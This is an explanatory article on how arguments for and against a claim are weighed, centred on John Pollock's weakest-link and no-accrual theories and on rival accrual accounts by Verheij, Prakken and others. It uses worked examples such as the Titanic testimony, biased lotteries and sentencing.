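# Comparing the weight of arguments for and against a claim

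## What it means for one argument to outweigh another

Weighing arguments means comparing the reasons for a claim with the reasons against it to decide what to believe. Juries and historians do this constantly, usually without a stated rule. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules, but these often lead to different conclusions from the same set of arguments.

The sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912 led to a dispute of this kind, as survivors gave the American and British inquiries conflicting accounts of how the ship went down. Encyclopedia Titanica reports Bill Wormstedt's 2003 count, in which 13 people testified that the ship broke apart and only 4 said that it sank in one piece. Charles Lightoller, the most senior officer to survive, insisted that it had not broken. Books often gave the minority's account until September 1985, when the wreck was found on the seabed in separate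 pieces.

Before that discovery, anyone reading the testimony had to weigh thirteen witnesses against four, with a senior officer among the four. If rank and training make a witness more reliable, the smaller group may have given the better testimony. The transcripts don't establish how much weight to give reliability relative to numbers.

### Defeasible arguments and their defeaters

Each witness supplies an argument. A survivor says that the ship broke in two, people who watch an event usually report it correctly, and so the ship broke in two. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because honest people make mistakes in the dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such reasoning "defeasible", meaning that it is compelling but not deductively valid. The premises of a defeasible argument give good reason to accept its conclusion, but new information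 can defeat the argument.

Deductive arguments are different, because nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of one without also rejecting a premise. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses swans to show the contrast. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. If they then find a black swan in Australia, they have to give up that conclusion, even though every swan in the original sample was white.

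The idea goes back to Aristotle, who discussed generalisations that hold only for the most part. In the late 1940s H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law, where a judge may find that a deal meets the standard definition of a contract but that some circumstance defeats the claim that a contract exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the same idea independently around 1980, while trying to program machines to reason about a changing world.

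Pollock himself contributed the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is an argument for the opposite conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, his word is a reason to deny that they all are. An undercutting defeater is an argument that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case, and it does not support the opposite conclusion. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) gives the standard illustration. An object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and red lights can make things of other colours look red, so the object's appearance is no longer a reason to think that it is red. But red things look red under red light too, so the lights are no reason to think that the object is some other colour.

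A rebutting defeater adds weight to the opposing side, while an undercutting defeater removes weight from the side its target supports. Two arguments for opposite conclusions rebut each other, but undercutting need not be mutual, since the object's red look is no reason to doubt that the lights are red. An undercutter can also restore support for a claim about a different subject. In Pollock's example, a reliable acquaintance, Simon, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is no evidence about swans, but it removes Herbert's objection to "all swans are white", so the original argument from the observed swans stands again.

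Thomas Dillon told interviewers that he had seen the *Titanic* break up, but told the British inquiry that it had not. The contradiction is a reason to put little trust in either statement, but it does not by itself favour either account of the sinking.

### The possible results of comparing two arguments

Argument strength here means how well an argument supports its conclusion before anyone considers the counterarguments. Pollock defines it in nearly the same way, as the degree of justification that an argument would give its conclusion if there were no arguments for any defeater.

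Comparisons of strength need only one relation, "at least as strong as". For two arguments A and B it leaves four possibilities:

- A is stronger than B if A is at least as strong as B, but B is not at least as strong as A.
- A is weaker than B in the reverse case.
- A and B are equal if each is at least as strong as the other.
- A and B are not comparable if neither is at least as strong as the other.

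Pollock gives examples of the first three. An object looks red at one moment and blue later. The earlier look is a reason to think that the object is still red, because things tend to stay as they were, but this reason weakens as time passes. The later look is a stronger reason to think that the object is now blue, so the observer can conclude that it has changed colour. In the example of equality, two people whom a listener trusts equally come into a windowless room. Jones says that it is raining, and Smith says that it is not. Pollock advises the listener to form no belief about the weather.

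His theory does not allow for the fourth result, because he assumes that numbers measure the strength of reasons, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes had denied that this holds for all reasoning. Keynes imagines someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, which is a reason to expect dry weather, but the clouds are black, which is a reason to expect rain. He held that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. He did allow that comparison clearly works when two arguments have the same conclusion and the second has all the evidence of the first plus a further fact in its favour. The second is then nearer to certainty. Comparison can fail when the two arguments rest on different grounds, as opposing arguments usually do.

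Keynes also caused confusion over the word "weight" by using it for the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument, whichever way that evidence points. New evidence always adds to weight in his sense, even when it makes the conclusion less probable. Saying that one argument outweighs another describes the balance between the two sides, which he called probability. In his metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference.

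### Why sets of arguments are a further problem

Even if people agreed on how every pair of single arguments compares, they might still not know which of two sets of arguments is stronger. An aggregation rule, meaning any rule that turns a set of arguments for and against a claim into one verdict or score, has to add something that the single comparisons do not contain.

Suppose one argument faces two weak objections, and another faces a single objection that is stronger than either of them. *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) sets out two principles for ranking such arguments. Under "cardinality precedence", the argument with fewer objections ranks higher, so the one facing the single strong objection wins. Under "quality precedence", an argument ranks lower if one of the objections to it is stronger than every objection to its rival, so the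 one facing two weak objections wins. Both principles sound reasonable, but no ranking can satisfy both in this case. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) includes both in its list of properties from the literature and notes that some properties on the list are incompatible.

Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, take the point further with a man named Luc, who is choosing between two holidays. The first has beautiful landscapes, a strong point in its favour, but it is very expensive and the local airline has a terrible reputation, which are two strong points against it. The second is in an undemocratic region, one strong point against. In its favour it has a tennis court, a swimming pool and a disco, which are three weak points. Luc regards all the strong points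 as equally important and all the weak points as equally important. Nothing about the individual arguments remains to be settled, and yet four rules give him four different answers:

- One rule compares the strongest point in favour of each holiday, and separately the strongest point against each. The first holiday wins, because it has a strong point in its favour, the second has only weak ones, and the points against are level.
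- Another treats a point against one holiday as a point for the other and looks only at the strongest points on each side. Both sides have a strong one, so the holidays are equal.
- A third counts the strong points for and against separately. The first holiday has more of both, so the two are not comparable.
- The last cancels a strong point in favour of a holiday against a strong point against it. One strong objection to each holiday remains, which leaves the matter to the weak points, and the second holiday wins by three to nil.

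Luc is making a choice rather than forming a belief, so his case only partly applies to beliefs. A swimming pool is something good about a holiday, whereas a witness's report is evidence of what happened. But in both cases there is a gap between the strength of single arguments and the strength of a set, and it is probably wider for beliefs. Dubois and colleagues assume that the importance of a group of arguments depends only on the importance of each member, which is often false of testimony. If two survivors discussed the sinking before they testified, their reports together may be little stronger than one alone, however credible each survivor is.

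### Kinds of argument strength

"Strong" can also mean several things when applied to a single argument, and some disputes over weighing are about which meaning is intended. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument at Utrecht University, starts from Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. He divides logical strength in two, which gives four kinds of strength.

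Inferential strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, regardless of anything outside the argument. By this standard, an argument that uses only deductive steps can count as stronger than one with a defeasible step.

An argument's contextual strength is how well supported its conclusion is once all the relevant arguments are considered. When Simon calls Herbert incompetent, the contextual strength of Herbert's testimony about swans drops sharply, but its inferential strength stays the same.

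Dialectical strength concerns how open an argument is to challenge in a discussion. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, gives the example of officials who give as little justification for a decision as they can, to leave less to attack on appeal. Counting existing objections can mislead, because an argument facing two objections that someone could still answer may be in a better position than an argument facing one that nobody can.

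Rhetorical strength is the power to persuade an audience. A speaker may gain it by answering an objection before the audience thinks of it.

An argument can be stronger than another in one of these senses and weaker in a different one. For example, one argument might go straight from a premise to its conclusion, while another gets there through an intermediate step. The direct argument is dialectically stronger because it has fewer places to attack. But if the audience accepts both steps of the longer argument and doubts the direct inference, the longer argument is rhetorically stronger. Prakken doubts that a single overall measure would be much use, since the kinds of strength serve different purposes. He points to an evaluation of Debater, a computer system that takes part in debates, in which twenty people judged whether the first speaker's performance was decent. It is unclear which kind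 of strength they had in mind, or whether they all had the same one in mind.

The aggregation rules compared below deal mainly with inferential and contextual strength. They start from how good each argument is on its own and determine how well supported the claim is, given the arguments on both sides. Whether the arguments would persuade an audience is a separate question.

### The standing example

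The example used to compare the rules has four weak arguments for a claim and one strong argument against it. The strong argument is a rebutting defeater, which means it is a reason to think the claim false but does not attack the reasoning of the other four. The example has two sets of numbers because some rules use probabilities and others use scores.

| Arguments | Side | Likelihood ratio for the claim | Score from 0 to 1 |
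|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak arguments, each | For | 2 | 0.3 |
| One strong argument | Against | 1/10 | 0.8 |

A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a survivor in a distant lifeboat had a 60 per cent chance of reporting a break if the ship broke, and a 30 per cent chance if it did not. Her report of a break has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 opposes it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. The evidence in the strong argument is ten times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true, so it favours the opposite conclusion by 10 to 1.

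The probability of a claim after seeing evidence depends on both the likelihood ratio of the evidence and how probable the claim was beforehand. Evidence with a ratio of 2 raises the probability of a claim from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, but from 1 per cent only to about 2 per cent.

When there are several pieces of evidence, it matters how they are connected. Two pieces are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. For example, suppose two survivors in separate boats each have the 60 and 30 per cent chances above, and there is initially an even chance that the ship broke. Someone who does not know what happened should give the second survivor a 45 per cent chance of reporting a break. If the first survivor reports one, that figure rises to 50 per cent, because a break has become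 more likely. Someone who knows that the ship broke stays at 60 per cent whatever the first survivor says, because the reports are connected only through the event itself.

If the two had compared notes, the first report would help predict the second even for someone who knew the truth, so the reports would not be conditionally independent. Keynes made a weaker assumption when he discussed two people reporting on one event. He supposed only that the first report would not make a similar second report less likely for someone who knew what had happened. The likelihood ratios in the table don't determine whether the five arguments are conditionally independent, so a rule that combines the ratios has to add an assumption about that.

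The scores in the last column measure how well each argument supports its own conclusion before any counterargument is considered, from 0 for no support to 1 for the most an argument can give. They are stipulated separately from the likelihood ratios, and no formula turns a ratio of 2 into 0.3 or a ratio of 10 into 0.8. If the claim and its denial start out equally probable, those ratios correspond to probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.91, which don't mean the same thing as the scores. So when a rule that uses likelihood ratios and a rule that uses scores give different results on this example, the cause may lie in the numbers as much as in the rules.

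## The strongest argument decides

The simplest aggregation rule compares the strongest argument for the claim with the strongest argument against it, and the stronger one wins. The number of arguments on each side makes no difference. Pollock defended a version of this rule from the 1990s until his death in 2009. He wanted a theory that a machine could run, and he programmed an early version into OSCAR, his automated reasoner.

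### The weakest link

Most arguments have several premises and steps, so applying the rule first requires a way to determine the strength of a whole argument. Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, quote the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can be no greater than that of its weakest link. Reid's remark sets only an upper limit. Pollock held that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest part, so he also had to show that the other links do not weaken it further.

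Pollock starts with deduction. Suppose a conclusion follows from 100 independent premises, each with a probability of .99. The probability that all of them are true is .99^100, or about .37. If strength worked like probability, nobody could be justified in believing a conclusion that needed all 100. Yet an engineer designing a bridge will calculate the size of a girder from a hundred separate measurements. Pollock therefore holds that deduction from justified beliefs yields justified beliefs, however many premises there are. The conclusion must then be at least as well justified as its weakest premise. It can't be better justified than a premise it depends on, so the two are equally justified.

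The next step extends this to defeasible reasons, such as the reason that an object's red look gives for thinking that it is red. Suppose that the object looks red. Infer, defeasibly, that it is red. Then drop the supposition and conclude that if the object looks red, it is red. This short argument has no premises, so its strength can come only from the reason itself. Pollock points out that anyone can rewrite a defeasible argument in this form, with one "if" statement for each defeasible step and deduction for everything else. The rule for deduction then covers the whole argument:

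strength of an argument = the minimum of the strengths of its premises and of its defeasible reasons

Under the weakest link principle, an argument that has premises of strength 0.9 and 0.7 and uses a reason of strength 0.8 has a strength of 0.7. Adding another hundred premises of strength 0.9 would leave it at 0.7.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected the assumption about deduction. Two uncertain statements are usually less likely to be true together than either is alone, and he called the habit of joining them as if no certainty were lost "conjunctivitis". Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, his last paper on the subject, replies that the size of the loss depends on how the statements are related. Joining a statement to itself or to a reworded copy, for example, loses nothing. A mind that followed Kyburg would have to check for such copies whenever it joined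 two beliefs, and no procedure can always tell whether two statements are logically equivalent. People sense how strong their reasons are quickly and without deliberate calculation, much as they see objects. Pollock infers that the underlying calculation must be simple, as taking a minimum is.

Pollock's bridge example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because engineers allow a safety margin, so a girder can be strong enough even if several measurements are slightly wrong. Pollock also came to suspect an exception to his principle. A generalisation from observed cases gets stronger as the cases accumulate, and even a doubtful case may add some support, so the generalisation could be better justified than some of its premises.

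### Why a second argument adds nothing

Pollock denied that, in reasoning about what to believe, several arguments for the same conclusion combine into one joint case with its own strength. Most people assume that this combining, called accrual, happens, because two reasons seem better than one.

In his example, Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then Smith says so too. A listener believes Brown because people usually tell the truth. Pollock calls this kind of inference the statistical syllogism: most things of one kind have some property, this is a thing of that kind, so it has the property. The higher the probability, the stronger the reason. But there are two probabilities here:

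- the probability that a statement is true, given that one person asserts it
- the probability that a statement is true, given that two different people assert it.

Nobody can calculate the combined strength of two people's agreeing statements from their separate strengths alone, because it also depends on how people in their community behave. Pollock imagines a community whose members make their assertions independently of each other, so agreement makes a statement more likely to be true. In another community, people tend to confirm each other's statements only when they are making them up, so agreement makes a statement less likely to be true. A single speaker could be right 80 per cent of the time in both communities. But when two speakers agree, the listener should be more than 80 per cent confident in the first community and less than 80 per cent confident in the second.

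This is a good argument against any fixed formula for adding strengths, but a weaker one against accrual itself. Defenders of accrual reply that two arguments can combine into a case weaker than either alone.

Pollock still had to explain why agreement between people so often strengthens a conclusion. In an example from Pollock's last paper, Carlos comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and then Susan comes in and says the same. Pollock counts one argument from Carlos's word, one from Susan's, and a third from the fact that both of them said it. Experience shows that two more or less independent reports are more reliable than one, so the third argument is the strongest. It alone determines how well the belief is justified, and the strengths of the three arguments do not accrue. In another example, Bill and Stew are jokers who are each reliable alone but likely to be playing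 a trick when they announce something surprising together. If they both say that it is raining in Tucson in June, the listener should doubt them. Pollock's general rule is that a conclusion supported by several separate undefeated arguments is only as well justified as the strongest of them makes it.

Under this rule, a historian has to treat the accounts of the thirteen people who testified that the *Titanic* broke apart as one argument, rather than adding up thirteen separate ones. The strength of that argument depends on how often that many witnesses to such an event agree on something false. It could be much stronger than the best single testimony or hardly stronger.

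The difficulty comes when nobody knows the joint probability. Pollock himself gives a medical example. Herman has symptoms that make it 60 per cent likely that he is lactose intolerant. For people with his symptoms, a positive result on one test raises the figure to 70 per cent, and a positive result on a different test raises it to 75 per cent. Herman tests positive on both, but no one has studied patients who do. Pollock admits that most people would think the two results together are a better reason than either alone, but under his rule they are only as good as the better test.

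He again defends the rule on computational grounds, arguing that rewording an argument should not make its conclusion better justified, and that no quick procedure can always tell a reworded argument from a new one. That may be true, but a doctor doesn't need a perfect procedure to see that two different tests are not one test reworded. Herman's case remains the best reason to doubt the rule.

Pollock applied the rule only to belief. For choices, such as Luc's choice of a holiday, he thought independent reasons normally add up.

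### Ties

When the strongest arguments on the two sides are equally strong, neither side wins. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls this collective defeat. If every argument in a group has a defeater in the group, and no undefeated argument from outside defeats any of them, then they all fail and a reasoner should accept none of their conclusions. This is why he advises withholding belief when Jones and Smith disagree about the rain.

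When opposing arguments are equally strong, a sceptical reasoner withholds belief, while a credulous reasoner picks one of the conclusions. Pollock, in *Rational Cognition*, a draft book, takes these names from the AI researchers John Horty, David Touretzky and Richmond Thomason. Some researchers saw the choice between the two policies as a matter of taste, but Pollock thought credulous reasoners "just wrong". He argues that if someone admitted to having no better reason to think that it is raining than that it is not, but chose to believe that it is raining, nobody would call them rational.

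The computer scientist Jon Doyle argued for credulity in conversation with Pollock. He said that someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites should pick one at random, because either is better than no picnic. Pollock replies with the example of a doctor whose evidence is evenly divided between two diseases. If neither disease is serious when left alone, but the treatment for one would be dangerous to a patient with the other, the doctor should wait. A reasoner that settled its beliefs by chance would treat the two cases alike, because it would have lost the information that the evidence was tied. Pollock therefore separates belief from action. A person should first record the tie, and may then act at random if the stakes favour doing so. On this view, Buridan's ass, the legendary donkey that starved between two equal bales of hay, should have eaten from either bale while still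 believing that neither was better.

Collective defeat has a more disputed consequence for lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, there is an excellent reason to think that any given ticket, say number 7, will lose. But there is an equally good reason to think the same of each of the other tickets, and if they all lose, number 7 wins. This counterargument has 999,999 premises, but by the weakest link principle it is still as strong as the reason to think that number 7 will lose, because each premise has equally good support. The two arguments are equally strong, so nobody is justified in believing that number 7 will lose, however unlikely it is to win.

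Kyburg and others thought it reasonable to believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose. Pollock replies with the example of a ticket that costs a dollar and has a one in a million chance of paying a billion. The ticket is well worth buying, but someone justified in believing that it would definitely lose would have no reason to buy it.

### Weaker counterarguments

In his 1995 book, Pollock treated defeat as all or nothing. Prakken and Horty explain in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that a weaker counterargument had no effect on its target. In 2001 Pollock gave up this view and held instead that a weaker counterargument lowers the justification of the winning conclusion. He called such counterarguments diminishers.

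Pollock's example of two forecasters, from his last paper, shows why. Jones is a professional whose predictions of rain are right 90 per cent of the time. Smith bases his predictions on whether his bunion hurts and is right 80 per cent of the time. If Jones predicts rain and Smith predicts a dry day, a listener may still have a weak justification for expecting rain. If Smith were right 89 per cent of the time, Pollock thinks the listener would have no adequate justification for believing either of them. Under the 1995 theory, Smith's prediction would make no difference if he were right 89 per cent of the time, but would cancel Jones's completely if he were right 90 per cent of the time.

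To work out the size of the reduction, Pollock writes J(x,y) for the justification that remains when an argument of strength x faces a rebutting argument of strength y. He wants J never to be more than x, and never to rise when the argument gets weaker or its opponent gets stronger. These requirements do not settle what happens when both arguments get stronger, so he adopts three conditions that do:

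- J(x,0) = x. An argument with no opposition keeps its full strength.
- If y is at least as large as x, then J(x,y) = 0.
- J(x+ε, y+ε) = J(x,y) for any ε of zero or more. Strengthening both sides by the same amount changes nothing.

The proof has two cases. If x is no larger than y, the second condition gives 0. If x is larger, the third condition lets us subtract y from both strengths, so J(x,y) = J(x−y, 0), which equals x−y by the first condition. The remaining justification is therefore the difference between the strengths, or zero if the argument is not the stronger one. The proof depends mostly on the third condition, which Pollock assumes without argument.

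Subtraction makes sense only on a scale where differences have a meaning. Plain probabilities don't provide such a scale, as the lotteries below show. Pollock measures the strength of a reason by finding the statistical argument that exactly balances it. If that argument uses a probability r of at least .5, the strength of the reason is log(r/(1−r)), the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, a probability of .5 has strength 0, .9 has strength 0.95 and .99 has strength 2.0. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing odds. Jones's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and Smith's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of rain, or a probability of .69. If Smith were right 89 per cent of the time, the probability of rain would be .53.

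Pollock's main evidence for diminishers is a pair of biased lotteries. In both, ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning, and every other ticket has a better chance. One lottery has 10 tickets, and the other nine each have a .111111 probability of winning. The other lottery has 10,000 tickets, and Pollock gives each of the rest a probability of .000011. As in the fair lottery, the argument that ticket 1 will lose has a counterargument, which is that all the other tickets will lose and so ticket 1 will win. This counterargument is as strong as the reason to think that any one of the other tickets will lose.

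| Lottery | Reason to think ticket 1 loses | Weakest link of the counterargument | Strength left | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tickets | .999999 (strength 6.00) | .888889 (strength 0.90) | 5.10 | .999992 |
| 10,000 tickets, Pollock's figures | .999999 (strength 6.00) | .999989 (strength 4.96) | 1.04 | .917 |
| 10,000 tickets, corrected | .999999 (strength 6.00) | .9999 (strength 4.00) | 2.00 | .99 |

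Subtracting the probabilities themselves would leave only .11 in the small lottery, far too little to justify a belief that is obviously reasonable. On the logarithmic scale, the belief is justified. Pollock concludes that the belief is no longer justified in the large lottery, although earlier in the same paper he says it may still be reasonable.

The corrected row is needed because Pollock's figures for the large lottery are inconsistent. One ticket must win, yet 9,999 tickets with a probability of .000011 each have only an 11 per cent chance of winning between them. If they share the remaining probability equally, each has about .0001, and the strength left is 2 instead of 1.04. The large lottery still weakens the belief that ticket 1 will lose, as Pollock wanted to show. Whether a strength of 2, equivalent to .99, still justifies the belief depends on where one sets the threshold.

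A deeper problem with the example is that Ticket 1 has the same one-in-a-million chance in both lotteries, so a gambler should treat it the same way in both. The example supports diminishers only if Pollock is right that a belief can be less justified without being less probable.

### Counterarguments that work together

Although Pollock rejected accrual, he allowed two counterarguments to combine in one situation. His example is an insurer estimating the chance that a driver named Helen will have an accident this year. Women drivers have a 3 per cent chance, and reckless women drivers have a 10 per cent chance. Helen seems reckless, so the insurer should use the 10 per cent figure, because it uses more of the known information about her.

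The insurer is more certain that Helen is a woman than that she is reckless. Suppose that the argument for 3 per cent has strength 5 and the argument for 10 per cent has strength 4. If these were the only considerations, the insurer would have to use 3 per cent, the less informed figure. But Helen's recklessness is also a reason not to apply the figure for women drivers in general to her. This undercutting defeater has strength 4, so it reduces the strength of the argument for 3 per cent from 5 to 1. The argument for 10 per cent then wins, with a remaining strength of 3.

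Pollock calls this collaborative defeat. He sorts an argument's defeaters by whether they depend on the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater always does, because rebuttal is mutual, while an undercutter like the one about Helen does not. He counts only the strongest defeater of each sort and adds their strengths, so a second rebutting defeater no stronger than the first adds nothing.

### Objections to the later theory

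Prakken and Horty quote Pollock in 2007 saying that his 1995 proposal was incorrect and that his later one, "or a minor variation of it", might be correct.

Pollock's 2001 change also fits poorly with his case against accrual. If Smith, with his bunion, disagrees with Jones, Smith's prediction lowers the justification for expecting rain by a fixed formula. If he agrees, his prediction adds nothing unless the listener knows how often the two are right when they agree. But how often Jones is right when Smith disagrees also depends on the two forecasters, and it could differ from what subtraction gives. Pollock's two communities of speakers seem to count against a fixed formula for disagreement as much as against one for agreement.

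Wei and Prakken, in *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, object that subtraction treats a tie like a clear defeat. If Jones says that it is dry and an equally reliable Smith says that it is raining, the claim "it is dry" gets 0. If Smith is far more reliable than Jones, the claim still gets 0, although it is surely in a worse position. For an argument of strength x and an opposing argument of strength y, both on a scale from 0 to 1, they propose replacing x−y with x(1−y) whenever y is no larger than x. Two opposing arguments of strength 0.8 then get 0.16 each, while an argument weaker than its opponent still gets 0.

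The difference matters when further reasoning depends on a tie. Suppose two people's reports, each with a strength of 0.8, disagree about whether the morning forecast was for dry weather or rain, and an afternoon forecast of rain has a strength of only 0.1. By Pollock's rule the report of a dry forecast keeps no strength, so the afternoon forecast decides. By Wei and Prakken's formula it keeps 0.16, enough to defeat the afternoon forecast. That seems wrong, because the other person's report is just as good a reason to expect rain. Pollock himself was unsure about cases like this, and found no agreement about them at a workshop on defeasible reasoning. Wei and Prakken's formula also has a jump, because an argument of strength 0.8 keeps 0.16 against an equally strong counterargument but nothing against a very slightly stronger one.

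Wei and Prakken's objection about undercutters is more persuasive. They let an undercutter weaken only the reason it attacks, not the conclusion directly. Suppose an argument has a premise of strength 0.3 and a reason of strength 0.9, and faces an undercutter of strength 0.5. Pollock takes the minimum, 0.3, and the undercutter reduces it to 0. Wei and Prakken reduce the reason from 0.9 to 0.45. The premise is still the weakest link, so the argument keeps its strength of 0.3.

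Other critics question the weakest link principle itself. Pardo and colleagues discuss what happens when two opposing arguments share their weakest step. Suppose a faded label suggests, with strength 1, that a bottle of wine is from 1990. One expert says the 1990 wines have aged well, with strength 3, and another says they have spoiled, with strength 2. Both arguments rely on the label, so they tie at strength 1. But anyone who accepts the label should side with the first expert. A variant called disjoint weakest link solves this by leaving shared steps out of the comparison.

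Some theorists instead judge an argument by its last step. In a standard example, a man was born in Scotland, so he is probably Scottish (strength 1), and Scots usually like whisky (strength 3). But he loves fitness, and fitness lovers usually don't like whisky (strength 2). If we compare the two arguments by their weakest links, we conclude that he doesn't like whisky, since 2 beats 1. If we compare them by their last links, we conclude that he does, since 3 beats 2. The weakest-link rule seems better for questions of fact, because doubt about whether he is Scottish is a reason to doubt anything we infer from his being Scottish.

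Weakest link does have an odd consequence. Suppose we accept "he is Scottish" as probable, and his passport then confirms it. The argument for whisky no longer needs its weak first step, so its strength rises to 3 and it wins. Confirming an accepted claim has reversed another conclusion. The logician Phan Minh Dung counts this kind of reversal against weakest link, but changing one's mind seems reasonable here, since a passport is better evidence than a birthplace.

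Pardo and colleagues also prove a limit on deciding such cases by comparing arguments in pairs. Prioritized default logic is a method of reasoning that repeatedly applies the strongest available rule whose result does not contradict what has already been accepted. They show that if a system of attacks between arguments always matches this method's results, and meets a basic condition on what counts as an attack, then whether one argument attacks another must sometimes depend on rules in neither argument. Weakest link comparisons depend only on the two arguments being compared, so they cannot always match the method.

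### The verdict on the standing example

The claim in the standing example loses under Pollock's rule. Each of the four weak arguments for it has a score of 0.3, so the case for the claim has a strength of 0.3, while the argument against it has 0.8. With forty such arguments, the strength of the case would still be 0.3. The 1995 theory leaves the denial of the claim at its full 0.8, whereas subtraction lowers it to 0.5 and Wei and Prakken's formula to 0.56.

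The likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. If the claim starts out as probable as its denial, each weak argument gives odds of 2 to 1 for it, which is a strength of 0.3 on Pollock's scale. The strong argument gives odds of 10 to 1 against it, which is a strength of 1. The difference is 0.7, or odds of 5 to 1 against the claim.

Collaborative defeat does not help the claim, because all four weak arguments rebut the strong one and only the strongest of the four counts. In his last paper, Pollock raised the possibility that several arguments for a counterargument might strengthen it, even though arguments do not accrue in general, but he did not adopt this idea.

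The claim could still win if someone knew that claims like it are true more than about 91 per cent of the time when all four kinds of evidence are present. A figure of 95 per cent, for example, would be a fifth argument with odds of 19 to 1, which would outweigh the strong argument by 1.9 to 1. This joint figure cannot be worked out from the strengths of the four separate arguments.

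## Arguments on the same side combine before they are compared

Under Pollock's rule, a second argument for a claim matters only if the first one fails. Several researchers in artificial intelligence and law hold instead that arguments for the same conclusion accrue, so a reasoner should combine the arguments on each side before comparing the two sides.

### Two crimes and a clean record

Bart Verheij, in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* (1995), gives an example from sentencing. John has robbed someone, which is a reason to punish him, but a judge decides against it because John is a first offender. If John had injured someone instead, the judge would have spared him for the same reason. But if he had robbed and injured someone at the same time, the judge might have punished him even though he was a first offender.

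John's clean record defeats each of two arguments for punishing him when that argument stands alone, but loses to both together. Verheij calls this compound defeat, meaning that groups of arguments can defeat other groups. His formal model states separately whether the counterargument defeats each argument and whether it defeats the pair. When all three arguments are available, the result for the pair overrides the results for its members, so John's clean record no longer saves him from punishment, as it would without the injury.

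Verheij thinks that John's two crimes, robbing someone and injuring someone, are each a reason for punishment by themselves, and that treating them as premises of a single argument obscures this. The difference matters if John turns out not to have injured anyone. The single argument then has a false premise and fails completely, whereas the separate argument from the robbery still supports punishing him.

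The order in which arguments arrive creates another complication, which Verheij discusses in *Arguments and Defeat in Argument-Based Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Suppose the judge hears about the robbery first and then about the clean record, and so rejects the argument from the robbery. If the judge then forgets that argument, he or she will weigh the injury alone against the clean record and reject that argument too. To reach the right verdict, the judge has to remember the rejected argument from the robbery, because a later argument may revive it.

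Verheij replies that arguments for the same conclusion normally reinforce each other, but that more specific information can override this presumption, as it does in Pollock's imaginary community, where agreement between speakers is a sign of fabrication. Verheij thus defends accrual as a general tendency. But Pollock also held that the separate strengths of two arguments do not determine their joint strength. Verheij's model is not evidence against this, because someone has to enter by hand that the two arguments together win.

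John's case is also about what to do, and Pollock agreed that independent reasons for an action normally add up. The philosopher Shyam Nair gives a parallel case about belief in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016). Someone wants to know the colour of a bird's feathers. A friend seems to remember reading in a textbook that they are black. The person seems to remember that they were white in a documentary and in a travel guide. The friend's memory may be a better reason than either of the person's own memories alone, but a worse one than both together.

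Pollock could treat the agreement of the two sources as a further argument, but that argument requires a joint figure that nobody is likely to have, as with Herman's two medical tests. If arguments accrue, the person can judge directly that the two memories are stronger together.

### Weighing sets of reasons

Verheij took the idea of compound defeat from Reason-Based Logic, a formal system that the legal theorist Jaap Hage began and then developed with him. *Reason-Based Logic*, a chapter of Verheij's 1996 dissertation, introduces the system with the example of a couple planning a Sunday picnic. The national television forecast predicts rain all day, but it is unreliable for their district. This unreliability is an "exclusionary reason", which removes the forecast from consideration much as an undercutting defeater would. The man's father, a farmer for more than twenty years, also expects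 rain. On Sunday morning the sky is cloudless, and the couple decide that this is a stronger reason than the father's opinion.

If the forecast had been reliable for their district, they would have had to weigh the reasons again, this time setting the forecast and the father against the sky. They might still have trusted the sky, or decided that the two reasons for rain together outweighed it.

The logic represents such decisions with a relation, "outweighs", between two sets of reasons. A conclusion follows if the reasons for it outweigh all the reasons against it. Only two general conditions apply to the relation:

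- Two sets cannot each outweigh the other, though it may be that neither does.
- Any set containing at least one reason outweighs the empty set.

Everything else about which set outweighs which has to come from the people doing the weighing.

### Prakken's three principles

In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, Prakken (2005) proposes three principles that any account of accrual should satisfy. One is that a joint case can be weaker than the individual arguments in it. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but some runners find the combination less unpleasant than either alone, so for them it is a weaker reason to stay at home. Another runner may enjoy the combination so much that it becomes a reason to go. Prakken concludes that one cannot in general calculate the strength of a joint case from the strengths of its arguments.

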